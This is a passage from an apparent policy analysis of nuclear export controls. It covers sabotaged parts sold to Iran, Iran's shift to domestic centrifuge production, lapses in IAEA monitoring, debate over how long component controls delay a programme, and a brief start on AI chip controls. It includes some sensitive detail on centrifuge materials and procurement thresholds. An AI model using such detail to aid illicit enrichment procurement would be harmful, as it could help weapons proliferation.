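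Whether this was sabotage is disputed. King's College London treats the swap as a way to build a prosecution without letting controlled metal leave the country. Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a reprint of a New York Times report, presents it as part of a campaign against Iran's centrifuges and says the substitute tubes would have shredded at full speed. That is physically plausible, because the substitute metal was weaker than the original and would have left an IR-1 rotor with almost no safety margin at its operating speed.

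The prosecution explanation still fits better, because a saboteur would want the buyer to install the tubes, and a different alloy is fairly easy to detect. The King's analysts also could not establish that the metal was for Iran's nuclear programme, although the order would have been enough for one and a half to two cascades.

In a recorded call in December 2010, the buyer told an undercover agent that another company had supplied his customer three days earlier. If he was telling the truth, the licence refusal had delayed the purchase by nearly three years but had not prevented it.

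### Iran's own claims

Iran's atomic energy organisation exhibited imported equipment that it said foreigners had sabotaged, in 2012 and again in September 2014. The second exhibition included pressure sensors, industrial pumps and centrifuge parts. Outsiders found the displays hard to interpret even with photographs. King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014) carries a correction because it had mistaken a 2012 picture for a new one and identified some items as pumps that were probably centrifugal separators.

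Iranian politicians have made more dramatic claims. In September 2012 Alaeddin Boroujerdi, who chaired parliament's national security committee, said that Iran had found explosives in equipment from Siemens. Siemens denied doing any business with the nuclear programme. In 2014 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, told the New York Times that someone had tried to sabotage the cooling system of the Arak reactor. In January 2025 he said that Iran had discovered explosives inside a platform it had bought for centrifuges. Iranian officials evidently wanted people to believe they had caught saboteurs, but their statements are weak evidence of what was in the equipment because Iran released nothing that outsiders could test.

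Some claims from the other side have equally little evidence behind them. Lake repeats a story from a former Mossad officer, who uses the alias Michael Ross, that Israel and the United States developed a plan in 1998 to sell Iran a chemical that would slowly gum up its centrifuges. Ross does not describe a delivery.

### Why the public record is biased

Public cases probably make tampering look easier to detect than it is, because they are mostly operations that a buyer, an inspector or a court uncovered. The most successful operations would stay secret, since the buyer would blame its own engineers and the intelligence service would keep quiet so that it could use the method again.

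Public claims probably overstate the damage, because nearly everyone involved gains by exaggerating. ISIS accuses the Tinners of encouraging inflated accounts of their role to avoid prosecution. American officials can take credit for Iranian setbacks without offering proof. Iran can blame foreign enemies for its own poor workmanship, though it also has reasons to hide real losses. Official denials don't help either, because, as Ford points out in *Nonproliferation and Covert War*, serving officials would issue them whether or not they were true.

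Production figures cannot establish whether sabotage reduced Iran's output. Lake reports that monthly output of low-enriched uranium at Natanz fell from 90 kg in autumn 2008 to 70 kg by the end of the year, from the same centrifuges. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the machines ran at 20 percent efficiency and could not rule out sabotage as one cause. Michael Adler of the Wilson Center thought that inexperience or a poor design could explain the problems. Output recovered to 85 kg by the end of 2009 and later reached about 120 kg, but Iran had added machines by then.

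### What tampering costs

An intelligence service that sells only faulty goods will soon lose its customer, so it may have to let good ones through. If it alters one part in a hundred, the buyer still gets 99 working parts. An article in Inside Story cites an unnamed European official who said that Urs persuaded his father and brother to keep supplying Khan, and to help run the Malaysian plant, while they informed the CIA. In *Fallout*, Collins and Frantz complain more broadly that the agency let Khan's network trade for more than 25 years.

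This matters little if the buyer could have obtained the same item elsewhere, such as an ordinary pump that ten other firms sell. But the Tinners also had about 200 pages of copied nuclear weapon designs, and Swiss prosecutors warned that the family might have hidden more copies. The aluminium swap avoided this problem because the buyer received nothing that needed a licence.

Defenders of such operations say they also yield intelligence, but an informant can provide names, drawings and shipping dates without altering anything. George Tenet, a former CIA director, claimed that "a series of daring operations" gave the agency access to Khan's network from the late 1990s, according to Arms Control Wonk (2008). The data copied from the Tinners in June 2003 came less than four months before the seizure of the BBC China's cargo. A bugged pump does produce new information, but the buyer may find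 the bug, which can be fatal for the supplier. Iran hanged Ali Ashtari, an electronics vendor, in 2008 after he confessed to passing on equipment that Israel had bugged.

Secrecy can also obstruct justice. American officials pressed Switzerland not to expose or prosecute the Tinners' intelligence work, and wanted it to hand over or destroy the sensitive files. In August 2007 the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners or the American agents for political offences such as espionage. In November it ordered officials to destroy all the evidence seized from the family, not only the weapon designs. Albright and Rietz put the number of files destroyed at about 900,000. The parliamentary committee called the order disproportionate and noted that the United States had proposed storing the designs in a nuclear-armed state, where Swiss prosecutors could still consult them.

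Inspectors also lost evidence when Switzerland destroyed the files. In two days with them, IAEA experts had found new information about the Khan network's business relations. They asked Switzerland to postpone destroying the less sensitive papers, which might have identified people and companies they didn't yet know about. The case against the Tinners survived because prosecutors found copies that had escaped destruction. The three pleaded guilty in 2012 under a deal that spared them further time in prison. The judges accepted it partly because they feared that a full trial would collapse.

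False material can confuse inspectors as well as the buyer. Exhibits from an American trial later showed that the CIA passed doctored blueprints for nuclear-weapon parts to Iran in February 2000. emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015) quotes a Bloomberg report in which two diplomats said that, as a result, the IAEA would probably review the intelligence it had received about Iran.

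### How the buyer responds

ISIS blames Washington's clumsy intervention in Switzerland for alerting Iran to the sabotaged equipment, but Iran may already have been suspicious. Lake cites the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman's claim in *The Secret War with Iran* that Iran concluded in January 2007 that some of its European suppliers were fronts for British intelligence.

By Weiss's reasoning, such suspicion is a success. A senior American official told Lake that sabotage "forces the Iranians to make machine parts themselves", which can slow them down. The argument was stronger against the Soviet Union, which sought Western equipment because its own industry could not produce it. If a buyer can learn to make the parts, sabotage delays it only until it has learned.

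## Iran's move to making its own centrifuges

Iran learned to make most of its centrifuge parts. Inspectors counted the machines it installed for most of the time while it was learning, so its move from imports to domestic production is unusually well documented.

### From Khan's drawings to the IR-1

Khan's network first supplied Iran in 1987, with drawings of the P1 and a few sample parts. Tahir's two containers of used centrifuges followed seven or eight years later. Iran also acquired drawings of the more advanced P2 in 1994, according to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012). The UN panel's eight specialists monitored Security Council sanctions on Iran.

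Iranian engineers first tested a centrifuge successfully in the late 1990s, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Their version of the P1, the IR-1, joins aluminium tubes 40 cm long with maraging steel bellows to make a rotor assembly about 180 cm long. Iran Watch estimates that an IR-1 in a cascade produces about 0.8 SWU a year, well below Boureston's estimate for the designs Khan saw in the Netherlands.

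The P2 had a maraging-steel rotor. In 2002 an Iranian subcontractor decided that Iran could not make steel cylinders with bellows, so he switched to a shorter carbon-fibre rotor that did not need bellows. This is unusually direct evidence that a manufacturing difficulty changed a design. It is weaker evidence about the effect of export controls, because the obstacle he named was Iran's ability to make the part, not a shortage of steel. The obstacle also proved temporary, since experts believe that Iran's later IR-2m centrifuge combines carbon-fibre tubes with steel bellows.

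### Installed machines

Iran began installing centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz in February 2007, and IAEA inspectors counted them regularly until June 2025. In the table, the figures for 2012 come from the UN Panel of Experts and those for 2016 from Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The last row is an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran International reported. The capacity column assumes 0.8 SWU a year for an IR-1 and four to five times as much for an advanced machine, the ratio experts gave for the IR-2m in the panel's 2013 final report.

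| Date | IR-1 | Advanced types | Capacity if all ran, SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2012, all plants | about 9,500 | tests only | about 7,600 |
| Natanz, just before the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect | about 15,000 | about 1,000 | 15,000 to 16,000 |
| Natanz, enriching under the agreement | 5,060 | none | about 4,000 |
| June 2025, all plants | about 7,300 | about 14,700 | 53,000 to 65,000 |

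Iran's centrifuges slightly more than doubled in number between 2012 and 2025, but their potential capacity rose about seven- or eightfold. All of that growth came from better designs, because Iran had fewer IR-1s in 2025 than in 2012. Actual output was lower, since some installed machines were not running and Iran's centrifuges had often performed below their design level. Even so, capacity in 2025 was more than ten times that of the small hidden plant described earlier.

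The counts also help show when Iran stopped depending on imported rotors. By November 2009, about 5,900 machines at Natanz were enriching or under vacuum. Iran's known imports, about 2,000 components and the used centrifuges from Pakistan, could not have supplied that many. Unless it received large undiscovered shipments, Iran was making its own rotors in large numbers by then.

In early 2012 Natanz also had 6,177 casings with no rotors in them. Rotors may have been harder to make than casings, or crews may just have installed the casings first. Before the agreement took effect, Iran had about 15,000 IR-1s there, almost exactly the number of working machines and empty casings combined in 2012. United Nations sanctions were in force throughout but did not stop Iran from filling the casings.

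Making a part at home did not mean making its material at home. When Iran displayed three types of centrifuge in Tehran in February 2014, the UN Panel of Experts (2014) asked specialists which parts Iran could produce:

| Part | Material | Source of the material | Who made the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 casing | Medium-strength aluminium | Iran, probably | Iran |
| IR-1 rotor tube | High-strength aluminium | Imported | Iran |
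| IR-1 bellows | Maraging steel | Imported | Iran |
| IR-2m rotor tube | Carbon fibre | Imported | Iran |

These were expert judgements, not inspection results. A year earlier, the panel had written that there was little public information about Iran's production capabilities or its stocks of parts and raw materials.

### What Iran still bought abroad

Sanctions therefore shifted from finished parts to materials and instruments. In April 2013 the United States told the Security Council's sanctions committee about actual and attempted purchases of vacuum pumps, pressure transducers (electronic pressure gauges), maraging steel, aluminium alloys and magnetic tape. Other governments told the panel that Iran was looking for inverters and ring magnets. According to the panel, each centrifuge needs two ring magnets. This supports the lower estimate of how many centrifuges Pakistan could equip with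 the magnets it bought from China in 1995.

Carbon fibre worried the panel most, because in 2012 it judged that Iran could not make fibre good enough for rotors. That December, authorities seized 7,200 kg of Japanese-made fibre on a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Its stiffness was 230 GPa, only slightly above the dual-use list's threshold of about 224 GPa. Iranian buyers also asked for, and may have received, fibre with resin already in it. They said it was for uses such as wind-turbine blades and concrete repair.

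The seized fibre would have been enough for 3,600 machines even if each rotor took 2 kg. That is more than the roughly 3,100 needed to fill the section of Natanz that Iran was about to equip with IR-2ms. But the only recipient named in the documents was a private individual in Mashhad, so the fibre may have been for something else. The seizure also does not explain why Iran installed only about 1,000 IR-2ms before the agreement, because an interim deal halted further expansion at Natanz from January 2014.

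Hamid Reza Hashemi, an American who ran a company in Tehran, arranged another shipment of carbon fibre, worth $28,170, which reached Iran in 2008, the year Iran began testing carbon-fibre centrifuges at Natanz. British authorities intercepted a second shipment of 3,095 kg. In 2011 he tried to buy a filament-winding machine, and an American court convicted him in 2013. The UN Panel of Experts described the case in its final report of 2015. The panel also reported that the Malaysian company that was supposed to receive Nicholas Kaiga's aluminium tubes sent two shipments of aluminium to an Iranian buyer in July 2012, eight months after American authorities had substituted a weaker alloy in Kaiga's order.

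Only three of the 30 cases the panel investigated in 2013 and 2014 involved items on a control list. Governments stopped the goods in the other cases under catch-all rules, because intelligence had linked them to Iran's nuclear or missile programmes. One case involved several hundred inverters rated at up to 400 Hz. Some experts thought the inverters could fairly easily be upgraded to the roughly 1,000 Hz that Iran's centrifuges need, but the manufacturer said this was impossible.

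These cases include only what intelligence agencies noticed and chose to report. The panel's 2015 report contained no new cases. The panel suggested that Iran might be buying less, or that governments might be keeping quiet to protect the nuclear negotiations. In April 2015, Britain told the panel that it knew of an active Iranian purchasing network linked to TESA, the company that makes Iran's centrifuges, so the second explanation is at least partly right.

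The panel concluded in 2012 that sanctions were slowing some parts of the programme. The slow progress of the advanced machines fits that view, since Iran had P2 drawings in 1994 but started to install a carbon-fibre model in large numbers only in 2013. The panel acknowledged that poor design or manufacturing could also explain the delay. Installation counts cannot separate these causes or show how fast Iran would have progressed without controls. By 2025 Iran had about 14,700 advanced machines, so it must have imported enough fibre, drawn on stocks or learned to make its own, though the public record does not show which.

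### Counting rotors under the 2015 agreement

By 2015 Iran was making its own centrifuge rotors, so export controls, which operate at borders, could not stop it from getting them. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear agreement that Iran reached with six major powers that July, addressed this by putting inspectors in the workshops. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and centrifuge manufacturing in return for relief from sanctions.

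For 20 years, Iran was to declare its rotors and bellows and let the IAEA keep them under what SIPRI calls containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. The monitoring also covered flow-forming and filament-winding machines. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so a complete count of rotors gives the maximum number of centrifuges a state can have, including any in a plant inspectors have never seen. Iran also put about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms into monitored storage at Natanz.

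For ten years, sellers of certain nuclear-related and dual-use goods had to get each sale to Iran approved through a purchase channel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This gave Iran a legal way to buy the goods, and it should also have made illicit orders easier to recognise. If all lawful orders for listed goods go through one office, any order that bypasses it is a breach, so officials don't have to pick it out from thousands of innocent ones. The channel probably helped less with the unlisted goods that made up most of the panel's cases. The United Nations (2021) was still urging governments and companies to use the channel, which suggests that few did.

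The restrictions on manufacturing were also due to ease long before the monitoring ended. Iran's long-term plan allowed it to expand centrifuge production after eight years and to do more work on its two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016).

### What inspectors lost in 2021

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later and stopped observing them altogether on 23 February 2021. Inspectors have not verified Iran's manufacture of centrifuges or their components since that month, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency's remaining cameras and monitoring equipment under the agreement were removed in June 2022 at Iran's request. The IAEA says it has lost continuity of knowledge about the production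 and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and cannot restore it.

Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material. They could therefore count centrifuges installed in a cascade, but not rotors in a warehouse. The IAEA's figure of over 20,000 machines for June 2025 is good evidence of how many stood in the three declared plants, but it is only a minimum for how many Iran had made. Nobody outside the country knows how many more rotors exist.

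### Attacks on the workshops

Attacks on Iran's workshops destroyed equipment but also made production harder to follow. In July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz, and Iranian officials called it sabotage. The centre could have assembled several thousand advanced machines a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022). From Iranian video of the new centre, the institute estimated that it could assemble only a few hundred to several hundred a year.

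That estimate was a poor predictor of how many centrifuges Iran would install. Even at 900 a year, the new centre would have assembled only about 2,400 machines between June 2022 and February 2025. By then Iran had nearly 13,355 advanced centrifuges in place, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). Unless it already had about 11,000 in mid-2022, Iran must have enlarged the centre or assembled machines elsewhere. The explosion may well have delayed Iran, but an analyst who watched only the known assembly site would have badly underestimated its recovery.

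In June 2021 a small drone struck a TESA building near Karaj, west of Tehran, according to a New York Times report that Radio Farda's *آژانس* summarises. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. Iran then told the IAEA that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras, which the agency categorically rejected. By November the Wall Street Journal had reported that the workshop had resumed production, but Iran was keeping inspectors out and a senior diplomat said that the IAEA could not tell whether it had. Whether or not Iran believed its claim about the cameras, the attack gave it an argument for excluding the inspectors, who were the only outsiders who might have counted the rotors made there.

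Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on a much larger scale from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States later joined in. Besides the enrichment plants, the strikes hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, and they destroyed two buildings at Karaj. The IAEA based these findings on commercial satellite images, which can show a ruined building but not whether the machines were still inside. On the first day, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". If Iran moved even a few flow-forming or winding machines in time, it could still make rotors in quantity.

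### The position in late 2026

Sanctions returned soon after the strikes. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the agreement. This started a 30-day process for restoring six earlier resolutions (listed in Council of the EU, 2025), which came back into force at the end of September. The resolutions again forbid sales to Iran of most goods on the trigger and dual-use lists. Iran declared the agreement over in October, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The sanctions may make fibre and maraging steel harder to buy, but they did not restore monitoring of rotors.

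In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular activity that it could not explain at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). A new war with Israel and the United States began the next day. Three months of fighting barely changed the agency's overall assessment of the programme, Shafaq News reported. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

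The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 highlights a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They have still not seen it. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex there, but the IAEA says that, despite the declaration, it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

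Iran's uranium stock makes the missing count of rotors more serious. Before the strikes it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which has already received nearly all the separative work needed for weapon grade. A hidden plant that used this material would need far fewer than the 1,600 P1 machines in the earlier example, so even a small unreported stock of advanced centrifuges could matter. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2026), but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

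No negotiations on nuclear limits were under way that month, and Iran had ruled out a return to regular monitoring in the current circumstances, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the figures for June 2025. Their last reliable figures for rotors date from before the monitoring broke down in 2021. Iran's production records would help if it handed them over. Foreign firms' records of the aluminium, steel and fibre they sold could provide a rough independent check, but would not cover unrecorded shipments.

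## How long component controls delay a determined state

Iran started its centrifuge programme in 1985 and began to install machines in the main plant at Natanz in February 2007, about 22 years later. It would have needed some of those years to learn the work even if every supplier had sold it everything it asked for, and it may have lost others to poor designs and bad workmanship. Export controls can account only for the rest.

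### Late parts and late programmes

A control can hold up a part for a long time without holding up the programme, because engineers work on several tasks at once. Take an invented programme with two tasks left. Making a cascade run properly takes 30 months, and obtaining frequency converters takes 15. Both tasks start on the same day and neither depends on the other. The programme therefore finishes after 30 months, and the converters could arrive up to 15 months late without making any difference:

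programme delay = months added to the converter task − 15, or zero if the result is negative

| Effect of the controls | Converters ready | Cascade ready | Programme finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 15 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| Converters take 12 months longer | Month 27 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| Converters take 24 months longer | Month 39 | Month 30 | Month 39 | 9 months |
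| Cascade work takes 6 months longer | Month 15 | Month 36 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Converters take 24 months longer and cascade work 6 | Month 39 | Month 36 | Month 39 | 9 months |

If the converters arrive a year late, officials can truthfully say that they delayed the purchase by a year, but the programme still finishes on time. Separate delays also cannot simply be added together. Holding up the converters by 24 months delays this programme by 9 months, and holding up the cascade work by 6 months delays it by 6, but doing both delays it by 9 months, not 15. If two agencies each claimed credit for one of these delays, they would together report two-thirds more delay than they had caused.

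A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date. A reasonable guess is that, for an early centrifuge programme, this is the work of connecting centrifuges into a cascade. In a 1960 study that the National Security Archive has published, the American contractor Union Carbide found no sign that anyone had yet run even two centrifuges connected together. It expected getting connected machines to work to take up an important part of the time a new programme would need.

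The example assumes that the tasks are independent, but engineers can't test a cascade without any converters. If the cascade work had to wait until the converters arrived, the programme would take 45 months, and each month of denial would delay it by a month. A real programme probably falls between these extremes. It might need two converters for its first full cascade and about 20 for a small plant. Refusing the first two could then delay it more than refusing the other 18, although a licensing officer would probably consider the larger order more serious.

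### Kemp's comparison of about twenty countries

In 2014, Kemp investigated whether a state needs any foreign help to build centrifuges. According to MIT News, he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Few outsiders have had such access, though technical directors have some reason to stress how much their own teams did.

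In his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (US Army War College, 2014), Kemp reports that 17 of the 20 countries that successfully acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control. Fourteen developed such machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts this second count at 13 in his review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

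Small groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years, or 10 to 40 person-years of work. Australia's programme started with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had three to six researchers in its first three years. Former participants recall that Brazil's programme had 10 to 20 staff.

An American experiment of the early 1960s falls within the same range. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, paid Union Carbide to find out how easily another country could build centrifuges. According to Kemp's account, cited by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component in-house and ran a cascade at 80 percent efficiency within 15 months. That is at most about 19 person-years of work. But Union Carbide already knew how to handle uranium hexafluoride because it ran the diffusion plant at Oak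 Ridge, and the team could start from the design that Zippe had just reproduced in Virginia.

Kemp goes further than these counts, claiming that nearly any state could build simple centrifuges. In a passage that *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* reprints, he estimates that a plant for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, and that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it.

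How far the 14 cases support his claim depends on what counts as foreign assistance. Handing over a centrifuge design plainly counts, but selling a bar of metal may not. The Dutch had to get aluminium from Switzerland that was strong enough for their early rotors to exceed 350 metres per second. A programme that designs its own centrifuge can still depend on such an import, which a modern licensing office could refuse.

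### Secret estimates from the 1960s

Kemp also cites formerly secret American and British studies in support of his view. On the American side, Algie Wells of the Atomic Energy Commission believed by 1960 that 20 to 30 countries besides West Germany and the United States had the skills to develop centrifuges. Union Carbide estimated how many years three classes of country would need to build a small secret plant, and revised its figures in 1964. The National Security Archive gives both sets:

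| Class of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

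These estimates support Kemp about the industrial countries. For the poorest countries, they support the case for controls, since Union Carbide thought in 1964 that such a country could not succeed without foreign advisers and equipment. Even the intermediate countries would have to import some hardware. The 1964 study classed Pakistan as non-industrial. In 1975, Khan brought home the foreign knowledge that Union Carbide had thought such a country would need, and European firms sold Pakistan the equipment.

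The figures are also less reliable than they look. The estimate for an industrial country working alone rose from five years to eight, even though Union Carbide's own small team had succeeded in the meantime. In its covering letter to the earlier study, *Transmittal of Centrifuge Study* (1960), Union Carbide Nuclear Company stressed that it had "no special qualifications" for translating American requirements into those of other countries and had been short of time.

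### Which countries the comparison can speak for

All 20 countries ended up with centrifuges, so 14 out of 20 is not a success rate. The count leaves out states that tried and failed, and states that judged the job too hard and never started. The 14 successes are ample evidence that a state can manage without foreign assistance, but much weaker evidence that nearly any state could.

The successful countries also had advantages. Italy and Sweden, two of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, were industrial economies with good engineers. Programmes in the 1960s and 1970s could order strong aluminium and machine tools with little interference, long before the dual-use list of 1992. Their success without outside help therefore doesn't show that they would have succeeded as quickly, or at all, under today's controls.

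Kemp writes that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while the capabilities of states have grown for half a century, as quoted in *Expert*, a Nextgov news report on his article. He told MIT News that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, expects more states to become able to develop nuclear technology themselves, and cites an estimate that about 110 already have some ability to make dual-use components for nuclear facilities. But he considers the financial and technical barriers relatively high. He thinks developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale would probably cost at least a few hundred million dollars, whether a state worked alone or used stolen designs and illicit parts.

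Acton's figure is more than ten times Kemp's $20 million, but it includes the cost of developing the technology, while Kemp's covers a small plant using basic machines. Both could be right, and a state starting from nothing would have to pay for the development as well as the plant.

The evidence most awkward for Kemp concerns the countries that wanted weapons. His own chapter names eight that sought centrifuges for military purposes: Pakistan, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Iran, South Africa, Syria and North Korea. It lists black-market transfers to all but Brazil, and Acton thinks Brazil's centrifuges may also be based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco. In 2013, Albright and colleagues expected developing countries seeking nuclear weapons to keep depending on illicit trade. They said even newly industrialised countries often don't try to make everything themselves, because they can buy it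 on a world market. Their study had funding from a US Defense Department programme against weapons of mass destruction, and its recommendations include stronger export controls, but Kemp's list of transfers agrees with their account of how these countries behaved.

Controls could still cause delay even if these states bought parts only because buying was quicker than making them. If making a part takes two years longer than buying it, blocking the purchase adds two years to that task. The programme as a whole finishes later only if the task had less than two years of slack.

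### From a prototype to a plant

A few engineers can test one centrifuge, but a plant needs hundreds or thousands that run together for months. Brazil's programme eventually grew to 100 to 150 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005, according to José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian secretary for science and technology. That total overstates the cost of first enriching uranium, because Brazil had announced in 1987 that it could do so. It is still much closer to Acton's figure than to Kemp's.

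Kemp's best counterexample is the Soviet Union, which deployed simple centrifuges on a large scale to make material for weapons. This shows that an advanced design is not essential. But it is weak evidence about whether a small country could mass-produce even a crude one, because the Soviet government could assign whole factories to the work.

A state that already has low-enriched uranium needs a smaller plant, so it has less to manufacture. RAND made this point in a declassified memorandum for the Pentagon, warning that the wide availability of such uranium as reactor fuel would increase the threat from centrifuges. A programme that needs only a few hundred machines may be able to build them in the workshop that made its prototypes. Controls on parts would then delay it less than they would a programme starting from natural uranium.

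### Unwritten skill and bad management

Iraq struggled for several years to build centrifuges even though it had published information. Mahdi Obeidi, who directed its centrifuge programme, said he had obtained Zippe's report on the Virginia work from an Italian on its original distribution list. Iraq also had German engineers and much of a factory, but it had only just tested a centrifuge when war stopped the programme, more than three years after the start date that Wood and colleagues give. By comparison, Union Carbide's team had a cascade working in 15 months.

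Part of the difference may be skill that nobody can write down, such as how to balance a rotor or recognise a bearing that is about to fail. Australia's tiny team seems to show that good engineers can learn such skill by practice. If so, controls on parts cannot stop engineers from learning, but they can slow them down, because every broken test machine needs replacing.

Bad management may explain even more of the delay. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that rulers who interfere with their scientists and intimidate them slow down their own weapons programmes. Many of the states that export controls target have such rulers, so when one of their programmes takes 20 years, controls may account for little of the delay.

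Kemp's view that technical barriers make such weaknesses worse is plausible, but bad management can also reduce the delay that controls cause. Suppose that bad management doubles the cascade work in the invented example from 30 months to 60, and that controls force the programme to spend an extra 36 months on converters. The converters are still ready in month 51, nine months before the cascade, so the controls have not delayed the programme at all. Libya may have been close to this position, since it left many of its parts in their boxes.

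### Published estimates of delay

Very few people have estimated the delay that controls caused, and each estimate in the table comes from somebody with an interest in the answer. The first two rows give the difference between Union Carbide's 1964 estimates with and without knowledge of American work, so they concern secrecy about designs rather than controls on parts.

| Case | Who made the estimate | Method | Estimate | Interest |
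|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial country without American knowledge | Union Carbide, 1964 | Forecast of 8 years instead of 5 | 3 years for the programme | Official: its client wanted stricter secrecy |
| Intermediate country without American knowledge | Union Carbide, 1964 | Forecast of about 9 years instead of 7 | About 2 years for the programme | Official: its client wanted stricter secrecy |
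| Pakistan, tighter controls from 1978 | US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Official judgement | 2 years for the enrichment programme | Official: judging its own government's campaign |
| Pakistan, Dutch refusal of a lathe | Slebos's lawyer | Claim that the buyer obtained two elsewhere | A few months for the purchase | Private: represented the exporter |
| Iran, American refusal of aluminium tubes in 2008 | The buyer, in a recorded call | Claim that another firm supplied his customer | Nearly 3 years for the purchase | Private: negotiating with a seller |

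The American agency's figure of two years is the only one for the effect of actual controls on a whole enrichment programme. The agency had reason to choose a high number, just as Slebos's lawyer had reason to choose a low one. The estimates for the lathe and the tubes describe only how long a customer waited. An analyst could turn them into programme delays only by knowing what else the customer was waiting for.

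Officials have more often claimed a delay without giving a figure. The British Foreign Office thought that refusing converters might at best delay Pakistan, and the UN Panel of Experts judged in 2012 that sanctions were slowing parts of Iran's programme. Both claims are believable, but they would be true whether the delay was three months or five years.

The range in the table, from a few months to three years, is therefore a poor guide to how long a future control would delay a programme. A programme's own schedules would be much better evidence. If engineers had written down when they expected each part and what they could do without it, analysts could work out which shortages had delayed completion. Purchase records show that a part came late but rarely show whether anyone was waiting for it.

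Even a two-year delay can be useful. In the earlier illustration, it would raise the chance of exposing a five-year programme from 41 percent to 52 percent. But a government that gained that delay through a large diplomatic campaign, as the United States did over Pakistan, might have achieved more by putting the same effort into intelligence.

### Working on motives instead

Kemp's chapter concludes that no proposal to restrict supply seems to offer "any hope of success" against centrifuges. He judges the proposals by whether they would prevent proliferation, and a two-year delay fails that test. He still wants to keep controls. Nextgov reports that he considers them useful against high-performance centrifuges and non-centrifuge routes to a bomb. According to Jenkins, he also accepts that controls make the work harder by forcing a state to develop the technology itself and spend time solving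 the problems that arise.

If Kemp is right, governments should stop treating a state's inability to build centrifuges as a lasting protection. Instead of asking whether a worrying country can obtain enough maraging steel, they would have to ask why it might want a weapon and what could change its mind. Kemp told MIT News that other states would have to reduce the threat to a country that is motivated by fear. For countries that want prestige, he suggested building a norm that would shame a leader for seeking nuclear weapons, as already happens with chemical ones. He admitted that this would take time and require the United States to look seriously at the usefulness of its own arsenal.

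The historical record partly supports him. Most of the countries that became able to make weapons-grade uranium never made weapons, and they seem content with the ability alone. Jenkins counts only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. Export controls cannot explain why Sweden or Italy held back, since both had already mastered the centrifuge.

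But governments have found motives hard to change. Richard Cleary studied American efforts to talk Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan out of making nuclear fuel. In his introduction to the volume that contains Kemp's chapter, Sokolski calls the study a cautionary tale of failure. The 2015 agreement with Iran was partly an attempt to change its motives, but the United States left the agreement within three years. Estimates of what diplomacy achieves have the same weakness as estimates of delay.

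Delay can also give motives time to change, since a government may fall or a threat may recede before the plant is ready. Slow progress may even help change a government's mind, as the WMD Commission suggested happened in Libya.

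## The record of controls on AI chips and the inputs to making them

Controls on AI hardware raise the same problem of estimating delay, and there are only four years of evidence. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run AI models and the machines needed to make those chips. Many of the published figures on the effects of these controls come from companies that want to sell to China or from politicians who want to stop them.

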